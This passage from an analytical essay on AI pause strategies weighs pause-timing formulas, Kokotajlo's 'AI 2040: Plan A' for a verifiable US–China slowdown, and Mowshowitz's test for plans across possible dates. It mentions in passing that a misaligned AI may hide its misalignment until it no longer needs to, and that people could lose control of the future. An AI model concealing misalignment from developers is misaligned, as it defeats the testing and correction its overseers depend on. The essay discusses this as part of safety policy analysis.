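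The formula for switching plans supports their view of the probabilities. If the only choice is whether to pause, and there is a 20% chance that a pause is needed, pausing makes sense when a needless pause would do less than a quarter as much harm as a missed one. At 50%, it makes sense when a needless pause would do less harm than a missed one. If Grace is right about how the harms compare, someone who accepts either probability should pause.

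Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His objection, which gave the episode its subtitle, is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that baffles the public and most politicians might collapse within months and discredit the next attempt, whereas a later one could have broad support.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on two things. Let h be the chance that an intelligence explosion comes before the later pause, and assume that it would then be too late. Let q₁ be the chance that a pause holds if it starts now, and q₂ the chance that it holds if it starts later. Waiting is better if

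q₂/q₁ > 1/(1 − h).

With Erdil's 20%, waiting until the end of 2028 is worthwhile if a pause then would be more than 1.25 times as likely to hold as one now. With Kokotajlo's 50% or more, it would have to be at least twice as likely. With Christiano's one-in-three, waiting one year requires a factor of 1.5. Better understanding might well double the chance that a pause holds, because without political support that chance is very small to begin with. But understanding may not improve. Irving expects the main disagreements to persist until it is too late, in which case q₂ would be hardly higher than q₁. A company could also use the first months of an early pause to explain its reasons, so pausing and educating people are less mutually exclusive than the formula implies.

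### Replacing the window with a decade

A pause postpones crunch time. In July, Kokotajlo's group proposed a way to avoid most of it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make an agreement that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) set out the plan in an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. The plan's aim is about ten years of slower, more open progress, which is close to what Cotra said she would vote for.

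Kokotajlo gave four principles for a deal. First, the parties would buy time by banning intelligence explosions. Second, companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while protecting customers' privacy. Third, AI would spread widely, so that other companies and countries catch up and no small group controls it. Fourth, the extra progress would have to be reversible. If the deal collapsed after some years, a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go correspondingly faster, so the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

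The group estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later devices would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. This partly answers Hodak, since inspectors would mostly watch buildings and chips. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

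People would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field by the mid-2030s and stops there for a while. Economies are limited to doubling once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a dividend supports everyone else.

Kokotajlo argued that a pause of a few months would be too short. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test, fix and move on. Developers may also change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and at some of those points researchers will have to stop, reassess and even restart training. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a few years might be enough with huge numbers of aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times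 as fast. Under the plan, the pause could continue if alignment were still unsolved in 2040.

The group put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimated about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did. Together these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compared the plan to Russian roulette but considered every alternative worse.

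The dates are a more practical problem. In the scenario, candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate the options, and the winner acts after taking office in January 2029. In July Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and by November he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. On his own forecast, the president would probably act too late. In August he told Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that he considered 2030 already a late date for superintelligence. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One interim measure he favours would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

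### A plan for either date

On 18 November, Mowshowitz proposed a test for plans like these in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Under the test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He put the chance that AI could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thought it realistic, though unlikely, that people would lose control of the future that year. He had not seen any plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

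The table applies his test to the proposals above, and to a fund of the kind discussed earlier.

| Proposal | If the crucial events come in 2027 | If they come years later |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare laws and activate them on evidence | Only quick measures are ready | The slower safeguards have time to take effect |
| Halt work on algorithms until security improves | Could work if companies start at once | Companies lose months of progress but are harder to rob |
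| Pause one company and see who follows | Quick enough to try | The company resumes with a smaller lead |
| Plan A on its original dates | Probably too late | A deal is still possible |
| Wait until the public understands | Too late | A pause has more support |
| Spend a whole reserve in 2027 | The money helps, if anyone can spend it well that fast | Nothing is left |

The security pause does best because stronger protection is useful on either date, but it does the least about alignment. Someone who wanted to prepare for both dates would push for the pause now while working on verification, so that a broader deal would be possible if 2027 passed without a crisis.

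Any test of this kind depends on knowing roughly when the crucial events have begun. Mowshowitz, linking to a post by the journalist Kelsey Piper, accepts that recursive self-improvement will not start at a precise moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people are less and less involved in the work, and progress is accelerating and can be expected to keep accelerating through advances that would once have taken many years. He likewise treats the point of no return as a useful marker for a loss of influence that will probably be gradual.

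This seems right, and it makes Hadshar's uncertainty about crunch time less of an obstacle. A legal age of eighteen works well enough even though nobody can name the moment a child becomes an adult. But it works because everyone uses the same age, and Mowshowitz's marker includes a forecast that two informed people could easily dispute. Governments that wanted to act on the marker would have to choose a number.

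### What companies and governments had done by early December

About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in the summer saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response to the Hugging Face incident. But by 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) was listing new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the pause had not become the long halt that Christiano and Irving wanted.

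The same newsletter mentions that OpenAI had brought in "somewhat embedded evaluators". Together with METR's work at Anthropic, this is the clearest sign of companies doing what the September paper called for, although a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Sanders's demand for a halt had not become law.

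The closest thing to a rehearsal for crunch time was in cryptography. By 3 December, three US government bodies and eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, were urging everyone to move quickly to encryption that can resist quantum computers. The government statement concerned recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz concluded that AI will break through defences in ways people had not thought of. Cotra's plan also includes strengthening vital systems before attackers can exploit them. The officials and companies could agree quickly on what to do partly because the US standards agency had begun looking for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Alignment researchers have no finished standard for companies to switch to in the same way.
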